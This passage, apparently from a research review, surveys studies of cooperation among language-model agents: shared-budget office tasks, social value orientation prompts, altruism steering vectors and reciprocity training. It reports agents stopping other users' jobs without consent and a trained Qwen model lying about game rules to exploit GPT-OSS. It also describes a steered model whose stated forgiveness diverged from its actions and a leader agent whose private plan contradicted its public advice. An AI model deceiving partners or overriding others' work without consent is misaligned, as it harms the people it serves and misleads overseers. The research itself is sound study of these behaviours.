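*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) uses office tasks instead of games. In one task, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget for AI computing that is too small for all their jobs. Either a single agent serves everyone, or each researcher has a separate agent and the agents can message one another. The score is the value of the completed jobs as a share of the value the best possible plan would achieve.

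With Claude Opus 5 (2026), the single agent reached 64% and the team 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), the figures were 32% and 12%. Teams also did worse in three other settings, which involved merging code, booking clinic appointments and arranging group orders or trips. Part of the gap is expected because a single agent sees every request and has no rival to bargain with, so the teams' mistakes are more useful evidence than the gap itself.

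GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Opus 5 also spread results more evenly across users than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models. Ranking the agents by fairness or by how rarely they interfered would therefore give a different order than ranking them by total value.

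Many more agents did too little. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%. In the clinic, urgent patients needed appointments that routine patients already held. When Opus 5's agents failed to book an urgent patient on time, they had often chosen a later day instead of moving a routine patient. This looks like consideration for the routine patient, but it left urgent patients without care.

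Clearer instructions solved most of the clinic problem. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to offer alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. The single agent did not get these instructions, so the comparison isn't fair, but the result does show that the teams were able to do the work. Adding a team leader helped similarly in the computing task, because the leader was responsible for deciding which work mattered most.

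### Language models in the gridworlds

Cleanup and Harvest add movement and a limited view to these difficulties. An early attempt, *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024), placed language model agents in the Melting Pot version of Harvest alongside bots trained by reinforcement learning. The models chose high-level actions, and a bot moved once for every two moves a model made. To get the most apples for the group, the models had to spare the last apple on each tree and attack anyone who didn't. The small agents in Harvest also needed an envious agent to enforce restraint.

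In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), the language model writes a program that controls the agents in Cleanup, rather than moving them itself. The program can read every agent's position directly from the game, so a poor view of the board can't explain a failure. The rules are harsher than in the original game because each use of the cleaning beam deducts 1 point. The prompt describes the model as a game theory expert and the game as a social dilemma. A program that cleans the river may therefore reflect what the model has read about Cleanup more than any concern for other players.

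In OpenSocialJax, by contrast, the models choose every action themselves. Each of the five agents is a separate series of calls to a model and never sees the others' messages, notes or scores. The software records the rules each agent has discovered and where that agent last saw the others. After each trial, the model rewrites its notes as lessons and plans for the next trial. In the orchard, an agent hit by a beam returns to a starting point and can't act for 12 steps.

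These notes give Guo and colleagues some evidence about why an agent stops cooperating, which a small agent's movements on the board can't provide. Stated reasons can mislead, but Claude Opus 5.5's note that leaving apples to regrow was futile fits the situation. Claude had shown restraint among copies of itself, but it no longer expected anyone else to leave the apples alone.

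## Prompting and activation steering for prosocial motives

A designer can give a language model agent a prosocial motive without retraining it, either by describing the motive in the prompt or by steering the model's activations. The motive lasts only while the description or steering vector is in place. Researchers have shown that both methods change what models choose in short games, but they have rarely tested steered agents under harder conditions.

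### Social value orientation in the centipede game

In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. The shared pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with every pass. Whoever stops takes 75% of the pot, and the other player gets the rest. Stopping at the first turn gives the first player 30 points and the second 10. If the first player passes and the second then stops, the first gets 20 and the second gets 60. If both players are selfish and reason backwards from the end, the first player would therefore stop at once, although both would earn more if they passed for a while.

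*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) used two six-turn versions of a two-player game. If the players pass on every turn, both get nothing in one version (the zero ending) and 140 points each in the other (the fair ending). About 160 people had played each version, and the researchers also had their answers to the slider test for social value orientation (SVO).

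Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B, first played without any profile. The researchers then gave each model a real participant's six slider choices, the resulting angle and its category, and told it to act accordingly. They did this for all 56 profiles in the human sample and weighted the answers by how common each profile was. In some prompts the model played as a participant, and in others it predicted what a participant with that profile would do.

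At 11 of the 12 decision points, the chance of stopping fell as the angle rose. The table shows this chance at two angles, calculated from the curves Saponara and colleagues fitted to all models together.

| Turn | Zero ending, 0° | Zero ending, 45° | Fair ending, 0° | Fair ending, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 12% | 31% | 10% |
| 3 | 79% | 43% | 78% | 26% |
| 5 | 87% | 73% | 81% | 35% |
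| 6 | 90% | 93% | 59% | 28% |

The exception is the last turn with the zero ending, where passing would leave both players with nothing, so even an altruist should stop.

The last turn with the fair ending is the clearest test of the motive, because the player can't expect anything in return. By passing, the player gives up 40 points and the partner gains 80. An agent that followed the weighted-sum formula used for small agents would pass at any angle above arctan(40/80), or about 27°. The models changed more gradually, with their chance of stopping down to half at 13° and still 28% at 45°. Their choices were more cooperative under prosocial profiles, but didn't follow the exact trade-off between their own points and the partner's that the angle sets. Averaging over eight models may hide sharper changes in some of them.

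The profiles brought the models' stopping rates closer to people's. The average gap shrank from 32 to 24 percentage points with the zero ending and from 46 to 28 with the fair ending. Most models still matched people poorly. With the zero ending, deciding by coin toss would have matched people better than six of the eight models did. GPT-5.4 Mini had the best fit with the fair ending, but it almost always failed one of the questions that checked whether players understood the payoffs. It may therefore have been responding more to associations with the word "prosocial" than to any calculation of what each player would get.

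Saponara and colleagues also gave the models the slider test without a profile. The resulting angles didn't explain how the models played by default, and they shifted when the researchers reversed the order of the options. GPT-5.4 went from selfish to prosocial when it had to predict a participant's choices instead of making its own. The models can evidently act out an SVO profile without having a stable orientation of their own.

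### Five orientations in one settlement

The centipede experiment had no real partners, since the models answered each turn separately. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) put agents with different angles into the same group. In their game, Port of Mars, five players run a settlement whose health starts at 100 and falls by 25 each round. Each player gets 10 coins per round to spend on repairs, which restore one point of health per coin, or on resources that earn personal points. If health reaches zero, everybody loses. Ignoring random events, the players must spend an average of 5 coins each on repairs per round to keep health steady.

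All five players were copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024), with angles of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60° in their prompts. The prompts had the intended effect. The −15° player spent about 3 coins per round on repairs and used 60% of its opportunities to gain points by damaging the settlement, while the 60° player spent about 7 coins and used 20%. The settlement survived in 81% of games, and it tended to fail when the most prosocial players spent less than usual. But the repairs the altruists paid for also helped their competitive partners win. The −15° player finished with 10 points on average, compared with 4 for the 60° player.

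Slumbers and colleagues then made one player the leader. Groups survived less often when the leader had a high angle. The researchers suggest that selfish leaders talk others into contributing while giving little themselves. In one example, a −15° leader told the group to put the settlement's health first, then privately planned to spend as little as possible on it.

This is weak evidence that the agent was being deceptive. The model wrote every player's lines in the group conversation in a single call and wrote the private plans in separate calls, so what a player said was only loosely connected to what it planned. One of the two private plans in the paper also repeats a sample answer from the prompt almost word for word.

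### Stating a dislike of inequality

A prompt that states a dislike of inequality would be the closest match to the reward that Hughes and colleagues gave small agents. Abels and colleagues included such prompts in the experiment where Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 showed almost no inequity aversion by default. They wrote 24 profiles that combine concern for the agent's own payoff, the partner's payoff, equality and the environment in different proportions. Eight profiles include a dislike of inequality, and another eight include a preference for it. The prompts use ordinary language without a formula, so the model has to work out what its priorities mean for each choice.

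To check the result, the researchers estimated a utility function from the model's choices. For an agent that cares only about its own payoff X and about equality with a partner who gets Y, it reduces to

U = m · X − q · |X − Y|,

where m and q are the weights of the two concerns. Several of the profiles set them equal. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, this corresponds to guilt and envy weights of 1, a much stronger dislike of inequality than most people have.

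The estimated weights broadly matched the instructed priorities, although the match varied with the kind of preference, the model and the game. So a prompt can give a model priorities that it doesn't show by default. But the formula uses the same weight for the gap whichever player is ahead, so it can't separate guilt from envy. Testing whether guilt and envy suit different games, as they did in the gridworlds, would require a separate prompt for each.

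### Taking the donor's place

A prompt can also ask a model to see things from someone else's position. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested this on moral judgements in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. They described a donor who either helped another person or refused, told the model whether it already thought of the recipient as good or bad, and asked it to rate the donor as good or bad. Nearly all of the 21 models approved of helping a good person and disapproved of refusing to. The models disagreed mainly about donors who refused to help a bad person.

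The researchers then added instructions to the prompt and reported the effects on four models. To prompt empathy, they asked the model what it would have done in the donor's situation. To prompt universalisation, they asked what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged as the model did. The table shows the direction in which each model's judgements moved.

| Model | Empathy | Universalisation |
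|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Excusing donors who refuse to help a bad person | Judging only whether the donor helped |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Judging only whether the donor helped | Judging only whether the donor helped |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Blaming anyone who deals with a bad person | Blaming anyone who deals with a bad person |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Blaming anyone who deals with a bad person | Rating every donor as bad |

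An appeal to empathy made Phi-4 more lenient in judging donors and Llama harsher. After the universalisation instruction, Llama judged even donors who had helped a good person to be bad. Universalisation worked much better in the GovSim fishery, where the instruction gave the sustainable catch. When judging donors, the models had to work out what would happen if everyone followed their rule.

These differences could affect how much people help one another, because a good reputation attracts help. Pires and colleagues simulated populations in which everyone adopts a model's judgements and the recipient of help gains five times what the helper gives up. When everyone agreed on each person's reputation, people helped in about 24% of encounters if the norm was to blame anyone who dealt with a bad person, about 51% if it was to judge people only by whether they helped, and about 75% if it was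 to judge them that way but excuse refusing to help a bad person.

A more explicit instruction, to rate donors in whatever way would maximise cooperation, had a more consistent effect. All four models moved towards judging donors only on whether they helped, although this norm did worse in the simulation than the more lenient one. The models only judged donors and never had to give anything up to help someone themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether an empathy prompt would make an agent more generous.

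### Lessons from earlier games

Text in the prompt can also change an agent's behaviour without mentioning any motive. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* describes an attempt to teach cooperation through a series of games. Four models played a two-player prisoner's dilemma, a four-player version and a public goods game, each lasting three rounds. They then played ten rounds of a public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons from it, and the researchers added them to the next prompts.

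| Preparation for the final game | Average payoff in the final game |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 |
| All three games, random order | 182.0 |
| All three games, planned order | 153.6 |
| All three games, planned order, neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The full series of lessons lowered payoffs by 27.4%. Players received 20 tokens per round and would have finished with 200 each if they had all kept everything and punished nobody. The agents given the full series finished with less than that, and only punishment can have caused the shortfall.

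The lessons themselves caused the harm. When the researchers replaced them with generic advice, such as "consider your options carefully", agents that had gone through the same games earned more than agents with no preparation. The researchers also classified the agents' written reasoning and found pessimism carried over from earlier games in 62% of cases with the strategic lessons and in fewer than 5% with the generic advice. One agent decided to defect from the first round because it expected mutual defection to dominate, as it had in the prisoner's dilemma.

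The pessimism was reasonable in a three-round game but misleading in a longer one where players could punish free-riders. The lessons probably changed what the agents expected from others more than what they valued. A change in expectations can end cooperation even among agents guided by reciprocity or guilt. The series also started with games that reward defection, and the researchers didn't try a series that started with games where cooperation is easier.

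### Building an altruism vector

Steering requires access to a model's internal activations, so researchers do it with open models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, used Llama 3.1 8B (2024). They analysed it with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that express a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and many of them correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers built their vector in five steps:

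1. They had the model play the dictator game, dividing 100 dollars with another player, and changed one word in the prompt. As a "generous" decision maker, the model gave away 49.1% on average, and as a "selfish" one 22.1%. With neither word, it gave 46.4%.
2. At each of the model's 32 layers, they subtracted the activations under the selfish prompt from those under the generous prompt. They then measured how much of this difference lay along each feature's direction.
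3. They repeated this with eight variations of the prompts, which changed the amount of money, the wording of the task or the adjectives. They kept features that ranked highly every time and always pointed the same way, then selected the top 2,048, or 0.024% of all features.
4. They tested whether these features affected the choice. Keeping the generous prompt, they replaced the features' activations with those from the selfish prompt. Giving fell from 49.1% to 30.5%.
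5. They took 655 of these features, multiplied each one's direction by the difference in its activation between the two prompts, and added up the results within each layer.

If Δfᵢ is the difference in activation for feature i and dᵢ is its direction, the vector for a layer and the steered activations are

v = Σ Δfᵢ · dᵢ and h′ = h + α · v,

where h is the model's normal activation and α is the strength of steering. A positive α pushes the model towards its generous state and a negative α towards its selfish one. The prompt no longer needs to mention either.

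The 655 features are those that Zhang and colleagues could link to test questions involving either quick judgements or step-by-step reasoning. Replacing only the reasoning features lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, and replacing only the quick-judgement features lowered it by 1.0. Replacing both lowered it by 18.8 points, much more than the 11.3-point sum of the separate effects, so the two groups seem to depend on each other.

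### What the vector changes

The researchers then applied the same vector to games they had not used to build it. In the trust game, an investor decides how much of 100 dollars to send to another player. The amount sent triples, and the other player may return some of it. Without steering, the model sent 16.4% on average. With α at 1 it sent 43.2%, and with α at −1 it sent 2.8%.

In the public goods game, four players each had 20 dollars, and every dollar contributed paid 50 cents to each player. Steering also moved contributions in the expected directions in this game. Zhang and colleagues show this result only as plotted distributions, without averages, so it is less clear how much the vector changes contributions.

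For a placebo test, they steered the model while it answered three short puzzles, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost 12 dollars together and the bat costs 10 dollars more than the ball. The answers hardly changed, which suggests that the vector doesn't just make the model produce larger numbers. But each puzzle has one correct answer, and steering may have less effect when a model is confident. In nearly all the games, a larger number also meant giving or investing more. A stricter test would be to ask the model how much it would keep. Steering towards altruism should lower that number, while a vector that only made the model produce larger numbers would raise it.

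The vector may not be specific to altruism either. Zhang and colleagues report related effects on choices about risk and saving, which involve no other person. They note that these preferences tend to be correlated in people, but the overlap still makes the trust game harder to interpret, because sending money is partly a gamble that the other player will return some.

In the dictator game, positive steering mostly made the model more likely to choose an equal split. The features that most affected its choices were linked to words such as "split", "equal" and "zero", while features linked to emotions had almost no effect. This looks more like a stronger preference for equal shares, or a stronger habit of choosing them, than concern for the other player's welfare. A game in which the most generous choice isn't an equal split would help distinguish these explanations.

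### Sounding generous and being generous

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built their vectors from everyday situations instead of a game. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charity and helping coworkers, with instructions that encouraged either altruism or self-interest. GPT-4.1 mini rated the answers, and Sun and Zhang kept the pairs that clearly differed. The altruism vector is the average difference in one layer's activations between the two kinds of answer.

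In the dictator game, the model gave away 15 dollars out of 100 without steering and 55 at a steering strength of 3. Much stronger steering made its answers less coherent, and the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas, 2025) found a similar limit across 50 behaviours. As steering increased, a trait became more visible and then less visible. A designer therefore has to find a suitable strength, much as Hughes and colleagues had to find suitable weights for guilt and envy.

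Steering sometimes affected the model's written answers more than its choices. In one game, the model had caused another player to lose 100 dollars and could offer compensation. When Sun and Zhang increased the steering strength from 0 to 5, the altruism ratings that GPT-4.1 mini gave the model's answers tripled, but the compensation offered rose by only 50%.

A second vector, for forgiveness, produced an even larger gap between what the model said and what it did. In a trust game with a partner who had previously returned nothing, stronger steering made the model talk more about rebuilding trust but send less money, often about 30 dollars. The rating model scored these answers as very forgiving. The steered model's choices also became less forgiving when it could pay 5 dollars to take 15 from someone who had cheated. Someone who read only the model's explanations would have concluded that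 the vector worked.

Sun and Zhang also built vectors for what the model expects of others. These changed its predictions about another player's generosity more than the original altruism vector did, so the model seems to represent its own altruism and other people's at least partly separately. Such vectors could be useful where agents fail to cooperate because they expect betrayal, as they did after the strategic lessons. But Sun and Zhang measured only the model's predictions, so it isn't clear that higher expectations would lead it to contribute more.

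### Rewording, reversal and selfish partners

The effect of a prompt can depend on details that shouldn't matter. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, told five commercial models either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish" before ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They multiplied all the payoffs by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reversed this pattern.

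The prompts may explain part of this strange result. The game was set in a criminal interrogation, where "cooperative" could also mean helping the police. The payoffs were penalties, but players in the Chinese and Arabic versions were told to maximise a reward. A selfish player who took that literally would choose the option with the larger numbers, which Han and colleagues counted as cooperation. Neither problem explains why the scale of the payoffs mattered, so the size of the numbers probably also affected the models' choices.

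Steering has passed only easier tests of this kind. The altruism vector uses features that stayed consistent across nine wordings of the dictator game, and it affected games with quite different prompts. But neither steering study translated its games or rescaled the payoffs to check whether a steered model still behaved as intended. A vector doesn't depend on how the model interprets a word such as "cooperative", but it still acts on the model's interpretation of the rules, which can change with the language.

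Reversing the motive worked much better in Llama than in Qwen. Subtracting the altruism vector nearly stopped Llama from investing in the trust game. In Qwen, negative steering made little difference down to a strength of −2, and stronger negative steering made the model offer more money. Qwen gave only 15 dollars without steering, so it had little room to give less, but this doesn't explain the rise. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may have its own direction instead of being the opposite of altruism. Their prompting results fit this idea, since telling Qwen to be self-interested barely changed the ratings of its answers compared with giving no instruction. In Llama, the single word "selfish" cut giving by more than half. A designer can't assume that removing or reversing a generous motive will have a predictable effect in another model.

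There is direct evidence that selfish partners exploit agents made prosocial through prompts. The altruists in Port of Mars are one example. *NetworkGames* (2025) describes another, in which agents were prompted with one of 16 personality types. Agents with idealistic, feeling types kept cooperating with more calculating ones that defected, and so got the worst payoff in the game. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) cites similar concerns about GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, which all cooperated when researchers prompted them to be agreeable.

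No published experiment seems to have tested a steered agent over several rounds against a selfish partner. Both steering studies used single decisions, at most describing a partner's past betrayal in the prompt. A selfish partner could exploit a steered agent because the vector stays the same however the partner behaves, like the fixed concern for others that made Albarracin and colleagues' agents easy to exploit. A language model might still withdraw its cooperation if its tendency to reciprocate were stronger than the vector's effect. Testing this would require measuring what both players earn at several steering strengths.

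## Training language models on their own payoff, the group's payoff or reciprocity

Researchers can train a language model on the kinds of reward used to train small agents, rather than prompting or steering it. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, came closest to repeating the small-agent experiments this way. They trained models on their own payoff, on the pair's combined payoff, and with a rule that teaches reciprocity. Training on their own payoff made every model greedy. Models trained on the combined payoff cooperated, but a greedy partner could easily exploit them. The reciprocity rule avoided both problems in most runs.

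### Three games for two players

Each game lasts ten rounds.

- The prisoner's dilemma has its usual payoffs, shown in the table below. The prompts call the actions A and B and never name the game, which makes it harder for a model to rely on what it has read about it.
- In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players see all the values. They state how many of each item they want. If the claims exceed the supply, each player gets a share in proportion to its claim.
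- In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. Each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. They send one message each before making their claims. The game then reveals the hands and claims, which exposes any lie.

In both splitting games, the pair earns most when each item goes to the player who values it more. The table shows average payoffs per round if greedy players claim everything and cooperators claim all of what they value more, none of what their partner values more, and half of the rest.

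| Game | Both greedy | Both cooperative | Greedy player beside a cooperator | Cooperator beside a greedy player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 127.5 | 141.7 | 68.3 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 50 | 52.5 | 25 |

A player gains very little by being greedy in Trust-and-Split. If the player with the losing hand claims all the coins, it gets five of them, worth 5 points altogether, and reduces its partner's score by 50.

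### Own-payoff training

Piche and colleagues used GRPO to train LoRA adapters on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played against itself and learned only from its own payoff. All of them ended at the greedy level in every game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the models started above that level and drifted down to it. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before falling back, while Llama and Gemma started badly and went straight to greedy play. Training on their own payoff removed whatever cooperative habits the models had brought from earlier training.

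The Trust-and-Split agents kept telling each other honestly what hands they held, then claimed all the coins. They may have stayed honest because lying had no benefit, since a partner that always claims everything will do so whatever the message.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, got the same result with a different algorithm, PPO. They trained pairs of Gemma 2 models with 2 billion parameters on the prisoner's dilemma. In all five runs, both players ended up defecting and earned 1 point each per round.

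Own-payoff training need not end this way if the partners are varied enough. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, networks that process a history of moves much as a language model processes text. The agents trained with a diverse set of partners using ordinary reinforcement learning, and they learned to adapt to each partner during an episode and to cooperate. Piche and colleagues added older versions of the same agent as partners but still trained on own payoff, and their language models became greedy again, so older versions don't seem to provide enough variety. It is still an open question whether a wider range of partners would change this for language models.

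Training unrelated to game payoffs can also weaken cooperation. Liu and colleagues found that post-trained models cooperated less when they could see the last forty rounds instead of the last two. In six of the seven model families, this drop was larger after post-training than before.

### The pair's combined payoff

The simplest remedy is to reward each agent with the sum of both payoffs. For two players, this is the same as a social value orientation of 45° in the weighted-sum formula. Researchers who train models on moral rewards call it utilitarian. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way earned 49.9 points each, almost the maximum of 50.

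But when paired with a greedy agent trained on its own payoff, the cooperators earned 17.5 and the greedy agent earned 50.6. The greedy agent earned barely more than it would have by cooperating, while its partner earned about two-thirds less. The cooperators would have earned 25 if they had claimed all the coins whenever they had the winning hand, so they must sometimes have given up coins that were worth more to them.

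The prisoner's dilemma shows why a summed reward makes an agent exploitable. Against a defector, cooperating gives the pair 0 + 5 = 5 points and defecting gives it 1 + 1 = 2. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives the pair 6 points and defecting gives it 5. An agent that values only the total should therefore cooperate whatever its partner does, and a selfish partner should always defect. Garcia Segura and colleagues got this outcome when they gave one of their agents the summed payoff. The guilty agents in the gridworlds were at similar risk of exploitation once their training had ended.

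### Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to teach reciprocity to small agents, and Piche and colleagues adapted it to language models. The method changes how much credit each action gets in training but leaves the game's reward the same.

The method uses "advantages", which measure how much better things went than expected. For the language models, an agent's advantage in a round is its discounted reward from that round onwards, minus the average from other games that started with the same random seed. Own-payoff training uses only this number to credit an action. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

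credit(t) = A(t) + βγ · B(t) · Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ · A(k).

A is the agent's advantage, B is its partner's, and the sum runs over all earlier rounds k. The sum measures how well the agent has fared so far, with recent rounds counting more because γ is below 1. B(t) measures how well the partner is doing from the current round onwards. The designer sets the term's strength with β, and at β = 0 the agent trains only on its own payoff.

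Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent's advantage in the only earlier round was either 2 or −2. The sum is then 1.8 or −1.8. In the current round, the agent can help its partner, with advantages of −1 for itself and 2 for the partner, or hurt it, with advantages of 1 for itself and −2 for the partner.

| Earlier round | Current action | Credit from own payoff alone | Credit with Advantage Alignment |
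|---|---|---|---|
| Went well | Helps partner | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 1.8 = 2.24 |
| Went well | Hurts partner | 1 | 1 − 3.24 = −2.24 |
| Went badly | Helps partner | −1 | −1 − 3.24 = −4.24 |
| Went badly | Hurts partner | 1 | 1 + 3.24 = 4.24 |

Training an agent on its own payoff favours hurting the partner, whether the agent has fared well or badly. With the added term, the agent learns to help after faring well and to retaliate after faring badly.

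Duque and colleagues derive the term by assuming that the partner learns to maximise its own return and chooses actions more often when it expects a higher return from them. An agent can then change its partner's behaviour by changing the return each action brings. If it rewards good treatment and punishes bad treatment, cooperating brings the partner a higher return than defecting. The agent does not need to care about its partner's welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma, small networks trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move.

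The term depends on how well the agent has done, not on what its partner intended, so without a suitable baseline a run of losing hands could look like bad treatment. Comparing games with the same random seed, and so the same hands, removes much of this problem.

### How well reciprocity works in language models

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with Advantage Alignment eight times per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with one another and with a script that always cooperated. Against a script that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected too. The table gives average payoffs per round in the other two games.

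| Game | Partner | Advantage Alignment agent | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split No-Comm | Itself | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Split No-Comm | Cooperator | 134.0 | 102.7 |
| Split No-Comm | Greedy | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | Itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Trust-and-Split | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Trust-and-Split | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Against a greedy partner in Trust-and-Split, these reciprocal agents earned 8.7 points more than the summed-reward cooperators and only 1.3 points less than they would have earned by always being greedy.

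These averages include two runs out of eight in each splitting game where the agents ended up playing greedily. In the other six, the agents earned about 46 of a possible 50 points in self-play in Trust-and-Split, and about 119 of 127.5 in Split No-Comm.

The two greedy runs may also explain why the agents seem to exploit cooperators in Trust-and-Split. If the agents in those runs treated cooperators as the own-payoff agents did, agents and cooperators each earned about 43 in the other six runs. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation still puts the agents ahead, at about 131 to 114, so some of them probably did exploit partners that never retaliated.

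Prompting was a poor substitute for this training. Piche and colleagues told a model without it to play tit-for-tat and explained what cooperating and defecting meant in each game. The model reciprocated in the prisoner's dilemma, where it only had to copy a letter, but did not cooperate robustly in the splitting games.

### What the training depends on

Advantage Alignment needed two other changes to work in all three games: the comparison between games with the same seed, and a store of earlier versions of the agent, which served as partners in half the training games. The researchers removed each part in turn and trained three runs per version. The table gives the agents' average payoff when they play themselves.

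| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison by seed | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The term was essential in every game. Split No-Comm also required the earlier partners, and Trust-and-Split, where the hands are random and private, also required the comparison by seed.

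The strength β also has to be set carefully. Agents become greedy if it is too low, and if it is too high they can learn to do badly on purpose, because multiplying two negative advantages gives positive credit. Piche and colleagues chose a different value for each game, from 0.5 to 2.

In the runs that failed, the probabilities the model used to generate text drifted away from those the training software calculated. Learning then went wrong, and the agents often stopped following the required answer format. The theory suggests another difficulty, because Duque and colleagues prove that the added term has no effect once the agents are in equilibrium. Mutual defection is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, so the term does not help a pair that has fully settled into defection to leave it.

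The successful results also come from a single model family, Qwen 2.5. When the researchers applied the Trust-and-Split settings to Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down after about 400 training steps and the model's output became malformed. They didn't adjust the settings for Olmo, so this may be a tuning problem. Either way, the evidence for reciprocity training is much narrower than the evidence that own-payoff training produces greed.

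The method also needs the partner's rewards, but only during training. A developer has these when training copies of its own model but might not get them from a competitor.

### Training an agent to exploit its partner

Playing against greedy agents that learned elsewhere is a fairly mild test. Piche and colleagues also froze one model and trained another to earn as much as possible against it in Trust-and-Split. The frozen model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model from 2025, running with low reasoning effort. They trained the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B against it.

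After about 50 training steps, Qwen began to exploit GPT-OSS, and the gap in their payoffs kept growing. In some rounds it lied about the rules. When Qwen had scissors and GPT-OSS had rock, Qwen told GPT-OSS that scissors beat rock, so Qwen should get the coins, and GPT-OSS accepted. The same method worked against GPT-5 nano (2025) after about 150 steps, though this was a single run.

GPT-OSS may have lost these coins more through carelessness than generosity. In one such exchange, it reasoned about the arithmetic instead of checking the claim, and more reasoning might have caught the lie. The result still matters for cooperative models, because a partner that believes a false claim loses the same coins whatever its motive. It also shows that the effect of own-payoff training depends on the partner. Agents trained against greedy copies of themselves told the truth about their hands, while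 an agent trained against a trusting model learned to deceive it.

Frozen Advantage Alignment agents were much harder to exploit. Across eight runs, the agents trained against them couldn't get ahead and learned to cooperate, because the frozen agents retaliated and greedy play no longer earned a higher payoff.

Training a mid-sized model on its own payoff can also make it a strong bargainer. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained 30-billion-parameter model captured more than twice as much surplus as GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. It also did well against stronger opponents it had not faced in training. Two-party bargaining isn't a social dilemma of the kind studied here, but the result makes it less likely that trained exploiters threaten only small models or models given little time to reason.

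### Exploiting a partner that is still learning

A partner that is still learning can be exploited by influencing what it learns. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a "shaper" to do this. It plays five episodes of 20 rounds with a partner that updates its weights after each episode to increase its own payoff. The shaper sees how often each outcome has occurred, and updates its weights only after all five episodes, based on its total reward. It can therefore learn to give up points early if this makes the partner easier to exploit later.

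In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper eventually earned 3.96 points per round and its partner 0.10. The partner could have secured at least 1 point per round by always defecting. During training, the shaper first cooperated less, then cooperated just enough to keep the partner cooperating, and finally reduced its cooperation further. It succeeded whether the partner initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

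Shaping can also lead a selfish partner to cooperate. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper a bonus that made mutual cooperation its best outcome, and left its partner's payoffs unchanged. Both then learned to cooperate, and the partner earned 2.86 instead of 1. Unlike a summed reward, the bonus gave the shaper no reason to keep cooperating with a defector.

The Advantage Alignment agents have not faced this kind of opponent. Piche and colleagues froze them before training a partner against them, so the test doesn't show whether an agent that keeps learning after deployment would still reciprocate.

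### Group rewards in larger teams

Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, returned to the gridworlds Cleanup and Harvest and trained teams of seven language model agents, using models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each agent received a group reward equal to the total number of apples the team ate.

The models first needed help with movement. An untrained Qwen3 4B fired the cleaning beam in 95.8% of its actions but never turned to face the waste, so the team got no apples. Judged by cleaning attempts alone, these agents would have seemed highly cooperative. Training them on single movements merely raised the share of cleaning actions to 98.4%. Mao and Perrault therefore gave the agents a menu of feasible tasks, such as cleaning a particular patch of waste, and had ordinary software carry out the chosen task.

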